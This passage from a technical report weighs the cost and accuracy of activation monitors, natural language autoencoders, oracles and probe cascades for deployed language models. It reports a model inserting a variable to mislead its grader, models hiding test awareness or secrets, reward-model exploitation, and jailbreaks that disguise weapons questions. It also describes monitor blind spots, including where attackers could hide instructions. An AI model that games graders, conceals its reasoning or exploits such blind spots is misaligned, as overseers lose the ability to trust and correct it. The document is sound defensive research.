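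Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is sceptical of the broader claim. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also doubts that reading neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, since a combination of neurons may represent something that none of them represents alone. This second objection matters more for monitoring, but it also applies to short lists of SAE features.

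In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text, judging each neuron by the passages that activate it, its description and its effect on the output, without training a classifier. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could therefore be useful against a new threat until examples have been collected, after which a probe is probably the better choice.

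Spanioli and David measured the overhead of SAEs on a busy server, but no one seems to have done the same for neuron monitors. Reading a few chosen neurons should add about as little overhead as a linear probe, because the server only has to copy a few numbers per token. But when a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU usually holds only some of the neurons, so the monitor has to collect values from all the GPUs. And in a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron has a value only for the tokens that pass through its expert.

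Recording every active neuron would take far more storage than recording SAE features. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so about 8% matter. If the same share held for Gemma-2-9B, that would be about 1,100 neurons per layer for each token, compared with about twenty SAE features. At four bytes each, 1,100 neurons take 4.4 KB per token, more than half the size of the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, but their study traced how a model produces particular outputs, which may involve far fewer neurons than are active. An operator who wants a searchable record of all traffic may therefore still find an encoder worth running.

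## Running readers that explain activations in words

Unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder, a decoder-based reader describes an activation in ordinary sentences, but it has to run a language model for each reading.

### From an activation to a sentence

The verbalizer is the part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that describes activations in text. It has the same architecture as the model it monitors. Its fixed prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. For each token, a language model normally looks up an embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. At the placeholder, the server replaces the embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer then generates text one token at a time.

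The inserted activation has to be much longer than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer they read, and guess that the extra length keeps it intact through the verbalizer's early layers. Most of the prompt comes before the placeholder, so the server can compute keys and values for that part once and reuse them. Nearly all the compute goes into writing the explanation.

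An activation oracle answers a question instead. Karvonen and colleagues trace this form to LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, which trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. Karvonen and colleagues let the first two layers run and then add the activation to the placeholder's residual stream:

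h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the placeholder's own activation, v is the inserted one and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. This gives v the same length as h, so one oracle can take activations from several layers. They add v because replacing h with it made the oracle's activations grow too large during training.

In an NLA, only the verbalizer has to run live. The other half, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. It contains only the layers up to the one that the NLA reads, usually two-thirds of the model, and it processes a finished explanation in one parallel pass. Running it on every explanation would increase the arithmetic and the memory for weights by about two-thirds but add little delay.

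In return, the operator learns how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. A poor match suggests that the explanation leaves a lot out. The match is less useful for judging individual claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

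### Five million tokens for one transcript

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged that this made it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the verbalizer would write about 10,000 × 500 = 5 million tokens.

If both models are the size of Llama-3.1-8B and a GPU performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier estimates, the served model could process the whole transcript in under half a second, but the verbalizer would need more than three minutes of GPU time to explain it.

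Reading the 5 million tokens of explanations would then take a person about 250 hours at 250 words a minute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use another language model to grade each explanation. If the grader is as large as the verbalizer, it roughly doubles the computation.

The NLAs released for open models produce shorter explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an average of 130 tokens per activation and a maximum of 150. The study explained 4.7 million activations, which took about 610 million tokens. A service that handles 3 billion tokens a day produces that many activations at a single layer in just over two minutes.

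### Why the text arrives too late

A verbalizer as large as the served model writes at about the same speed on the same hardware. By the time it finishes a 500-token explanation of one token, the served model may have written 500 more tokens. At 20 milliseconds per token, the explanation arrives ten seconds after the token it explains. In the Azure conversations described earlier, the median answer had 41 tokens, so the user would usually have the whole answer before the first explanation was complete.

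If the server held back the answer and explained successive tokens in parallel, the user would wait ten seconds once instead of ten seconds per token, but the server would run out of memory after a few users. If a new explanation starts with every token and each is 500 tokens long, about 500 explanations are in progress for every user, and each needs its own KV cache. With a verbalizer the size of Llama-3.1-8B, these caches would take about 16 GB per user, as much as the verbalizer's weights.

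Checking a single activation before the answer starts is more realistic. Reading an 8-billion-parameter model's weights 500 times takes at least 2.4 seconds on an H100, so the check would delay the first token by at least that long. Otherwise, the explanations have to come after the answer, when they can still help an operator end a conversation or investigate an account but cannot stop that answer.

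### Cheaper readings and what they lose

The table lists arrangements that need less compute, with rough estimates in forward passes of the served model per token read. The reader is the same size as the served model unless a row gives other sizes. The NLA figures exclude the prompt.

| Arrangement | Forward passes per token read |
|---|---|
| NLA writing 500 tokens per activation | 500 |
| NLA writing 130 tokens per activation | 130 |
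| Oracle giving a one-word answer about each activation | about 30 |
| 4-billion-parameter reader writing 130 tokens per activation of a 34-billion-parameter model | about 15 |
| NLA writing 150 tokens about the average of 64 activations | 2.3 |
| Oracle answering one question about 1,000 activations together | about 1 |
| Second model reading the conversation itself | 1 |

To justify costing as much as the method in the last row, or more, a reader of activations has to find something that the text doesn't show. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that although their oracle could detect made-up answers, in an informal test a model with a simple prompt could too.

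An operator can get an answer from an oracle without having it generate text, by asking a question with two possible one-word answers and comparing the probabilities the oracle assigns to them. This takes one parallel pass over a prompt of perhaps 30 tokens, which can finish before the monitored model generates its next token if the server isn't busy.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested this method on the hard problem of detecting when a model has recognised a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave that belief out of its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each conversation. They then fed an oracle activations from before the sign appeared and asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation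 or deployment.

At its best setting, the oracle reached a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. The same model without oracle training reached 0.580 at its best setting. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, reached 0.717. Donnelly and colleagues consider none of the methods reliable. The scores may be inflated, because each is the best of many settings on the same test data. However, the strongest results came from activations just before the model began to reason, when it may not yet have recognised some tests, and this could have lowered the scores.

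If the operator knows the question in advance, these results give no reason to prefer an oracle to a probe, which uses a tiny fraction of the compute. The oracle's advantage is that an operator can ask a new question without collecting examples. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer, so the researchers give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted.

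**Many activations per question.** Karvonen and colleagues often gave the oracle every activation from a prompt at once. Each activation takes one position in the oracle's prompt, so a 1,000-token conversation takes little more than 1,000 forward passes. However, the answer can't be traced to a particular token, and the extra activations can make it less accurate. In a test with a secret word, the oracle did better with a single well-chosen activation than with the full sequence.

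**Averaged activations.** Bazzani and Mossing instead average neighbouring activations and have an NLA explain the average. This works better when more tokens carry the information. In one test, the served model had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Explanations mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's answer, and they mentioned it steadily less often as the averaging window widened. In another test, the model made up a result after a tool failed. Explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this, so averaging helped until the window grew longer than the passage.

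Bazzani and Mossing reduced the loss by also training the NLA on averages of 4 to 256 activations. This version recovered the secret word more often from wide windows and worked about as well as before on single activations. Averaging could still hide an attack that shows up in only one or two activations.

Shorter explanations hold less information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed explanations to two or three sentences, the reconstructor recovered substantially less of the activation. Stopping the verbalizer early would probably cut off the description of the current token, which comes last in its training examples.

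**Smaller and shared readers.** *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a small trained adapter network to translate another model's activations into inputs the reader can use. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, validation loss was 1.92 for a reader with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.64 for one with 4 billion and 1.51 for one with 14 billion, so most of the improvement came with the step to 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter reader also worked on Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times as large.

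An operator with several models could use one such reader for all of them, which would save memory and make it easier to fill batches. Each model and layer needs its own adapter, which in the default design has about 241 million parameters and takes up roughly 0.5 GB. The readers often got specific facts wrong, and the tests used texts of at most 64 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how the readers would perform on long conversations.

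Reusing a reader on a fine-tuned version of a model avoids training a new one but does not reduce the compute each reading takes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied released NLAs, unchanged, to twelve fine-tuned models, each hiding one of three words. The explanations named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. On prompts that contained none of the words, they named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, so the NLAs were extracting information from the activations that was not in the text.

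### False details

NLAs are more accurate about the subject of a text than about its details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records got the topic right but named a source that the text never mentioned. Anthropic points out that an investigator can catch such errors by checking the conversation. Claims about what the model intends or suspects are harder to check, and an operator would most want an NLA for those claims.

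More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training added unsupported details even as it made explanations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and measures. Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of unsupported details by training explanations to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, while keeping the gain in usefulness.

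Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy: for the last 50 iterations of training, a language model checked the explanations against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that the text can confirm or refute, so it may not improve the accuracy of claims about the model's intentions.

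A monitor can also raise a false alarm when the explanation is correct. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used a language model to judge, from each explanation alone, whether it described a threat. In one dataset of prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process, the judge flagged explanations 13 to 66 times as often inside the hidden instructions as outside them, which is good evidence that the explanations pick up the attack.

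In a second dataset, the judge returned yes at 68% to 86% of all positions, and no more often inside the attack than elsewhere. In that dataset, the model's system prompt included an instruction to protect an access code, so the explanations described guarding a secret even when there was no attack. An operator would have to test the judge on ordinary traffic as carefully as they test the reader.

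### Identifying an activation without describing it

Two papers from October 2026 question whether NLA training rewards truthful explanations. Training rewards close reconstructions, so an explanation has to distinguish its activation from others, but training never compares a true description with a false one of the same activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether reconstruction can distinguish an NLA's own explanation from unrelated or altered ones, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, which was then compared with the real one. The NLA's own explanation gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations. Against copies in which another model had changed a single claim, it gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time,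 where guessing would give 50%.

The geometry helps explain the difference. Changing one token of an explanation turned the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, a change easily lost in the roughly 22 degrees that already separated it from the real activation. The reconstructor can't confirm that a detail is correct, but it could still help catch engineering mistakes, such as the server matching an explanation with the wrong user's activation.

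The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations and one NLA, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also assumes that the original explanation is true. Since NLAs invent details, some of the altered copies may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result towards 50%. The reconstructor also isn't given the conversation, whereas a person who had read it could often spot the altered claim. These points weaken the result as a measure of how well a human investigator would do, but they don't make the reconstructor a better check.

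In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reach a similar conclusion by argument. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but in their view it doesn't show that the text correctly describes what the activation does in the model, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. They worry that a regulator who treats explanations as the model's true thoughts might also treat the absence of a worrying explanation as proof that nothing is wrong.

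How accurate an explanation must be depends on how the operator uses it. If explanations that mention malware reliably accompany malware requests, the operator can use them to decide which requests to review, even if the explanations misdescribe the model's computation. But to conclude that a model is deceiving its users, the operator needs the explanation to be accurate.

### Blind spots in oracles

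Oracles nearly always give an answer, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles guess even when they have little evidence. In a test on Gemma-2-9B models that were hiding a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Most of the oracle's answers were still wrong, and an operator could not have told which ones were wrong.

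Retraining an oracle for a new version of a model can make the oracle worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model hiding the same word named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B. They had expected each oracle to specialize in its own model.

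The information had reached these oracles, because a linear probe could still detect the hidden word in their internal activations. The word also became much more likely as an answer when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few middle layers. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout the training activations but was hardly ever the right answer.

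The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. The experiments also cover only one base model and artificial secrets. Still, they suggest that an operator should keep the old oracle after a fine-tune and compare it with any new one, because a newly trained oracle might miss a hidden behaviour that the fine-tune introduced.

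### Repeated themes and findings from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that investigators should look for recurring themes. They ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. In practice, they trust a specific claim more when it recurs and try to confirm it by other means.

This rule makes NLAs more useful but more expensive to run. Reading ten neighbouring activations to check one claim takes about 5,000 tokens of output. Repetition across these readings is also weaker evidence than ten independent readings would be, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the verbalizer could misread all of them in the same way. The test covered only claims about the text, so the rule may work less well for claims about the model's reasoning.

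The best argument for NLAs is what they have found in pre-release audits. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched, which led researchers to training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, which the model's output had never mentioned.

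NLA explanations also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of its 50 randomly sampled explanations referred to a test. By this measure, according to Anthropic, the model showed awareness of being tested in 16% of tests for destructive coding, though it never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations.

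The measure rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation merely encoding an artificial-looking prompt would respond in the same way. The evidence therefore shows that NLAs detect a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but it does not establish whether the model believes it is being tested.

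The measure also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in an answer of several thousand. Even explanations of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test.

In an auditing exercise, an AI investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. An auditor can accept a low success rate because one correct lead may be enough and there is time to check it.

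A live service has to act on far more output with far less checking. If it handled a million conversations a day and explained 50 tokens from each, the NLA would write 25 billion tokens a day. Even if the service flagged only 1% of the conversations, someone would have to check 10,000 a day.

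## Choosing which tokens, layers and concepts to examine

An operator who can't afford to read everything can monitor fewer requests, read fewer tokens in each, read fewer layers, or look for fewer concepts. The first three save money in the same way, because the running cost is roughly

requests × tokens per request × layers × cost per activation.

How much an operator saves by looking for fewer concepts depends on the method used to read activations. Dropping a probe saves almost no compute, but it saves the work of labelling examples. Running a full SAE encoder takes the same compute whether the operator uses one of its features or all of them. An NLA's compute depends on how much text it writes about each activation, not on how many concepts the text mentions.

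Monitoring a random 10% of requests cuts the running cost by 90% but misses nine out of ten one-off attacks. Sampling works better against persistent users. If a user sends r harmful requests and the operator checks a random fraction f of all requests, the chance of checking at least one harmful request is 1 − (1 − f)^r. With 10% sampling, the chance is 88% for a user who sends 20 harmful requests. The operator could then close the account, but the model would usually have answered several of the requests by then.

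### One activation or many

Spanioli and David tested how much accuracy their GateWatch rules lose by reading less of the model. They built rules of at most five logic gates for 24 classification tasks, with three levels of access to Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the rules' accuracy and the throughput, relative to plain vLLM, of a server running 1,000 of them.

| What the rules could read | Mean accuracy | Tasks on which they matched or beat the full SAE probe | Throughput |
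|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token | 74.0% | 1 of 24 | 97.6% |
| All 42 layers, last token | 78.5% | 7 of 24 | 97.5% |
| All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.5% | 10 of 24 | 97.1% |

Full access raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. It reduced throughput by only half a point because each rule computes few features. Full encoders reduce throughput far more when they cover all 42 layers.

Spanioli and David found that useful features were concentrated in part of the model, with 64% of the features in their full-access rules coming from layers 15 to 26. They also found that 61% of the features in these rules recorded whether something had appeared anywhere in the text, or at least twice, rather than only at the last token. An operator who needed to cut running costs could start with those twelve layers, although nobody has measured how accurate the rules would then be.

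Giving the five-gate rules access to all tokens raised accuracy on 14 tasks, lowered it on 7 and left it unchanged on 3. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 95.5% for recognising five-star Amazon reviews but fell from 98.3% to 96.6% for clickbait. One likely reason accuracy did not always improve is that full access offers about two million candidate features, while most tasks had only 924 examples for building rules and 100 for choosing among them. With so many candidates, some will fit the examples by coincidence.

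The rules also lose accuracy because they use so few features. Larger logic circuits, with up to 256 features, reached 79.2% on the last token at layer 20. Plain logistic regression on that same activation reached 83.8%, beating even the short rules that could draw on every layer and token. An operator should therefore try a plain probe on one layer before reading more layers.

These tasks mostly use short texts, which a model can often summarise in its activation at the last token. *Speculative Probing* (2026) argues that in some situations, probes on the last token perform worse than classifiers that use the whole sequence. Its monitor is for servers that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft module guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. The monitor adds a few learned positions after the text. These attend to the earlier tokens using keys and values that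 the draft module has already computed, so the monitor can use the whole text without scoring each token separately.

### The chance of hitting the right tokens

Probes are cheap enough to run on every token, but an operator using an NLA has to choose a few. Suppose a text has N tokens, and m of them would reveal a problem if the NLA explained them. A token picked at random misses all of these with probability 1 − m/N. If the operator picks k tokens independently, they all miss with probability (1 − m/N)^k, so the chance that at least one hits is

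1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

If 50 tokens are sampled at random from a 5,000-token answer, the chance of sampling at least one from a relevant 40-token stretch is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%. Raising the chance to 95% would take 373 samples. For a stretch of m tokens in an answer of N tokens, 95% takes about 3N/m samples, so a stretch half as long needs twice as many.

Evenly spaced readings work better than random ones when the relevant tokens are next to each other. If the operator reads every 100th token from a random starting point, the same 50 readings find the 40-token stretch 40% of the time. Reading every 40th token takes 125 readings and always finds it, whereas 125 random readings would find it 63% of the time.

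The operator must also decide how to divide the readings among conversations. With enough compute for 50,000 explanations, the operator could read 50 tokens from each of 1,000 conversations or one token from each of 50,000. If every conversation had a 40-token stretch like this one, the operator would find about 330 of these stretches with the first plan and about 400 with the second. Spreading the readings out is therefore slightly better for discovering that a problem exists, but reading many tokens from one conversation is better for judging that conversation, because the operator can check whether a claim recurs.

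The formula helps account for a weakness in Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises evaluations. On the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained only 50 random tokens per transcript, so they could easily miss a short statement in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

More samples would not have been a complete solution, because explanations of tokens right next to the statement didn't include any mention of a test either. If an NLA's explanations include the problem in only a fraction q of the relevant places, the chance of finding it is about 1 − (1 − qm/N)^k. When q is a quarter, the 33% chance in the example falls to 10%.

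Having another language model read the answer is a better way to find open statements than explaining activations. A reader the same size as the served model would need about one forward pass per token of the answer. Fifty explanations of 500 tokens each come to 25,000 tokens, or five forward passes for every token of a 5,000-token answer. Explaining activations is worth the extra compute only for finding what the model leaves unsaid. The NLA found such cases in these tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

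Sampling more tokens also produces more false alarms, since a single explanation is enough to flag a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary internal coding work. If false alarms occurred independently at each token, sampling 373 tokens instead of 50 would raise that rate from 4% to about 26%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, and false alarms are likely to cluster in such conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule of counting any hit among 50 tokens arbitrary, and recommend using its results to compare tests, not as estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested.

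### Choosing tokens by their place in the conversation

An auditor learns little from most tokens, even when an NLA explains them correctly. In *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) had small open models judge whether coding agents had cheated on their tasks. They then explained the judging model's activations at eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. The explanations mostly described the local text, such as command-line output or a table. For one task, they were nearly identical for an agent that cheated and an agent that didn't. Choosing the positions that the model attended to most didn't help.

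*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study from September 2026, tested many more ways of choosing tokens. The researchers first explained every token in thousands of transcripts, using the NLAs released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The transcripts came from four datasets: two of prompt injection, one of models that lie, and one of models trained to hide a secret word. A separate language model judged whether each explanation was about the relevant threat.

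They then checked whether anything known before an explanation is written could predict that verdict. They tried 13 signals from the monitored model, including its uncertainty about the next token, where its attention went and how much the activation changed from the previous token. They also tried 234 weighted combinations of two signals. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier using only the structure of the conversation: who wrote each token, whether it came before or during the final answer, and how far along it was.

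The structure classifier usually did best, without needing to run the monitored model. When relevant explanations were rare and the auditor could read only eight per transcript, 49% of the classifier's choices were relevant, compared with 39% for the selected pairs of signals and 19% for random choice. Single signals were unreliable because they rose for some threats and fell for others. Models were less uncertain than usual at hidden instructions, which are fluent text, but more uncertain where they were withholding a word. An auditor who assumed the wrong direction would do worse than one who chose at random.

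The researchers also measured how often an auditor would find at least one relevant explanation after reading only 5% of the tokens, as a share of the success rate from reading them all. When the structure classifier chose the tokens, this share was 99.5% for one prompt-injection dataset and 95.8% for hidden words, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random choice. Both methods reached 100% on the second prompt-injection dataset, but only because most explanations there counted as relevant wherever they came from. The structure classifier reached 81.3% on the dataset of lies.

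An auditor who wants several relevant explanations as confirmation needs to read more. When success required finding three, the structure classifier's success rate fell from 99.5% to 78.5% for prompt injection and from 95.8% to 56.8% for hidden words. Explaining even 5% of the tokens in live traffic takes a lot of compute because, at 130 tokens per explanation, the NLA writes 6.5 tokens for every token the service handles.

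The classifier may work less well on real traffic, because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. An attacker who knew which positions the operator checked could put the instructions somewhere else. The transcripts were short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so checking 5% of tokens required only about 4 to 13 explanations. On the dataset of lies, two-thirds of the relevant positions for Llama-3.3-70B were in system messages. Most of those messages told the model to lie, which an operator could have found by reading the prompt.

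An auditor can also add a question to create an informative position to read. Bowkis and Africa asked the judging model whether the agent had cheated, then explained the activation at its yes-or-no answer. This required fewer readings than sampling eight evenly spaced positions, and it worked better on two of their three datasets and about as well on the third. However, the question fixes the concept in advance, which gives up the main advantage of an NLA. A probe reading the model's response to the same question performed best overall.

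### Missing a token and missing a concept

An operator who misses the relevant tokens can find them by reading more of the text, but this doesn't help if the monitor can't detect the concept.

Even a probe that reads every token may detect something broader or narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a regulator requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors flagged cases like this just as well when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. The detectors had learned what violations usually look like, not how to apply a particular rule. Probes built only from examples of unsafe content also did no better than chance on regulatory violations, and vice versa, so an operator can't assume that a probe for one kind of harm covers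 another.

An SAE covers thousands of concepts, but its dictionary has gaps that are hard to predict. In the auditing exercise described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. Running that SAE on more tokens would have found more examples of these habits without revealing the motive behind them.

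Using only a few features can also make examples with different labels indistinguishable. In a task of recognising sad tweets, Spanioli and David found that with eight yes-or-no features, 95% of the examples shared their exact pattern with an example that had the opposite label, so no classifier using only those features could separate them. With 128 features the share fell to 0.2%, but most patterns in the test data had never appeared in training.

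An NLA has no fixed list of concepts, and one trained at the same layer as the SAE did mention the reward model. The researchers trained it from a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the advantage of starting with that model's knowledge. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. An operator who reads only one layer can therefore miss a concept, even with a tool that can in principle describe anything.

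These losses multiply. Suppose an operator monitors 10% of conversations and explains 50 tokens in each, and the NLA's explanations mention the problem at a quarter of the relevant positions. If the problem occupies 40 tokens of a 5,000-token answer, as in the earlier example, the operator would find about one problem in a hundred. The operator could run a probe for that problem on every token of every conversation, but only if someone had anticipated the problem and trained the probe.

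The table compares the three kinds of reader. The probe and SAE figures come from Spanioli and David's tests, in which 1,000 monitors read the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Latency in those tests is the increase in the 99th-percentile time per output token. The figures for the decoder-based reader are the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-parameter reader on an H100.

| Reader | Added latency | Memory for weights | Tokens covered | Concepts covered |
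|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.6% | 6.8 MiB for all 1,000 | All, if the operator wants | One per probe, chosen in advance |
| SAE with 16,384 features | 4.4% | 115 MiB per layer | All, but with more overhead on long prompts | Thousands, with gaps |
| Decoder-based reader writing 500 tokens | At least 2.4 seconds if the answer waits for one explanation | 16 GB, plus its KV cache | A small sample, such as 50 per conversation | Open-ended, but it can omit or invent things |

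## Sending only suspicious cases to dearer monitors

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every exchange, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's answer, and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a prompted model in this way, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running the prompted model on every exchange. They cite a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones as an early example of a cascade.

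### The cost formula

The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of running the first monitor, c₂ is the cost of running the second, and e is the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the first monitor passes on. *StepShield* (2026) applies this formula to the individual steps of AI agents. Fixed text patterns screen every step at practically no cost, and a language model judges the steps on which the patterns give no clear verdict, at $0.0003 each. In the test, 25.8% of steps went to the language model, so the cascade cost 74.2% less than judging every step.

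When harmful exchanges are rare, the escalation rate is almost the same as the first monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a probe flags 5% of the harmless ones. Even if the probe flags every harmful exchange, the escalation rate is only 5.01%. Harmless traffic therefore accounts for nearly all of the cost. In *StepShield*, the saving stayed between 74% and 75% whatever the share of misbehaving agents.

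A second monitor also makes alarms more trustworthy. Suppose the first monitor catches a share d₁ of harmful exchanges and flags a share f₁ of harmless ones, and the second has rates d₂ and f₂. If the two make mistakes independently, the cascade catches d₁d₂ of harmful exchanges and flags f₁f₂ of harmless ones, as *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, sets out.

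If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 5.5% of the harmless ones would escalate 95 harmful exchanges and about 55,000 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the escalated harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the escalated harmless ones would then flag about 86 harmful exchanges and 550 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.2% to 13%, but the number of missed harmful exchanges rises from 5 to about 14.

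This gain disappears if both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless requests. *Agentic Security* warns that this often happens when both stages use the same model with different prompts. In the extreme case, the second stage repeats every mistake of the first, and the operator pays for it without any benefit.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a cascade that starts with a probe. Some of these Anthropic researchers also worked on the retrained-layer classifier described earlier. Their system is meant to stop people from using jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

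Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across a codebase, or by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Anthropic therefore built a single exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but took 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, Anthropic tried a cascade of two language models, then replaced the first one with a linear probe.

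The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
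| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

In the final system, the probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

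Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. A monitor that refused 5.5% of requests would be unusable, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that many more false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only escalates exchanges.

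The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, about 8 times less than the cascade without a probe, and about 29 times less than the previous system.

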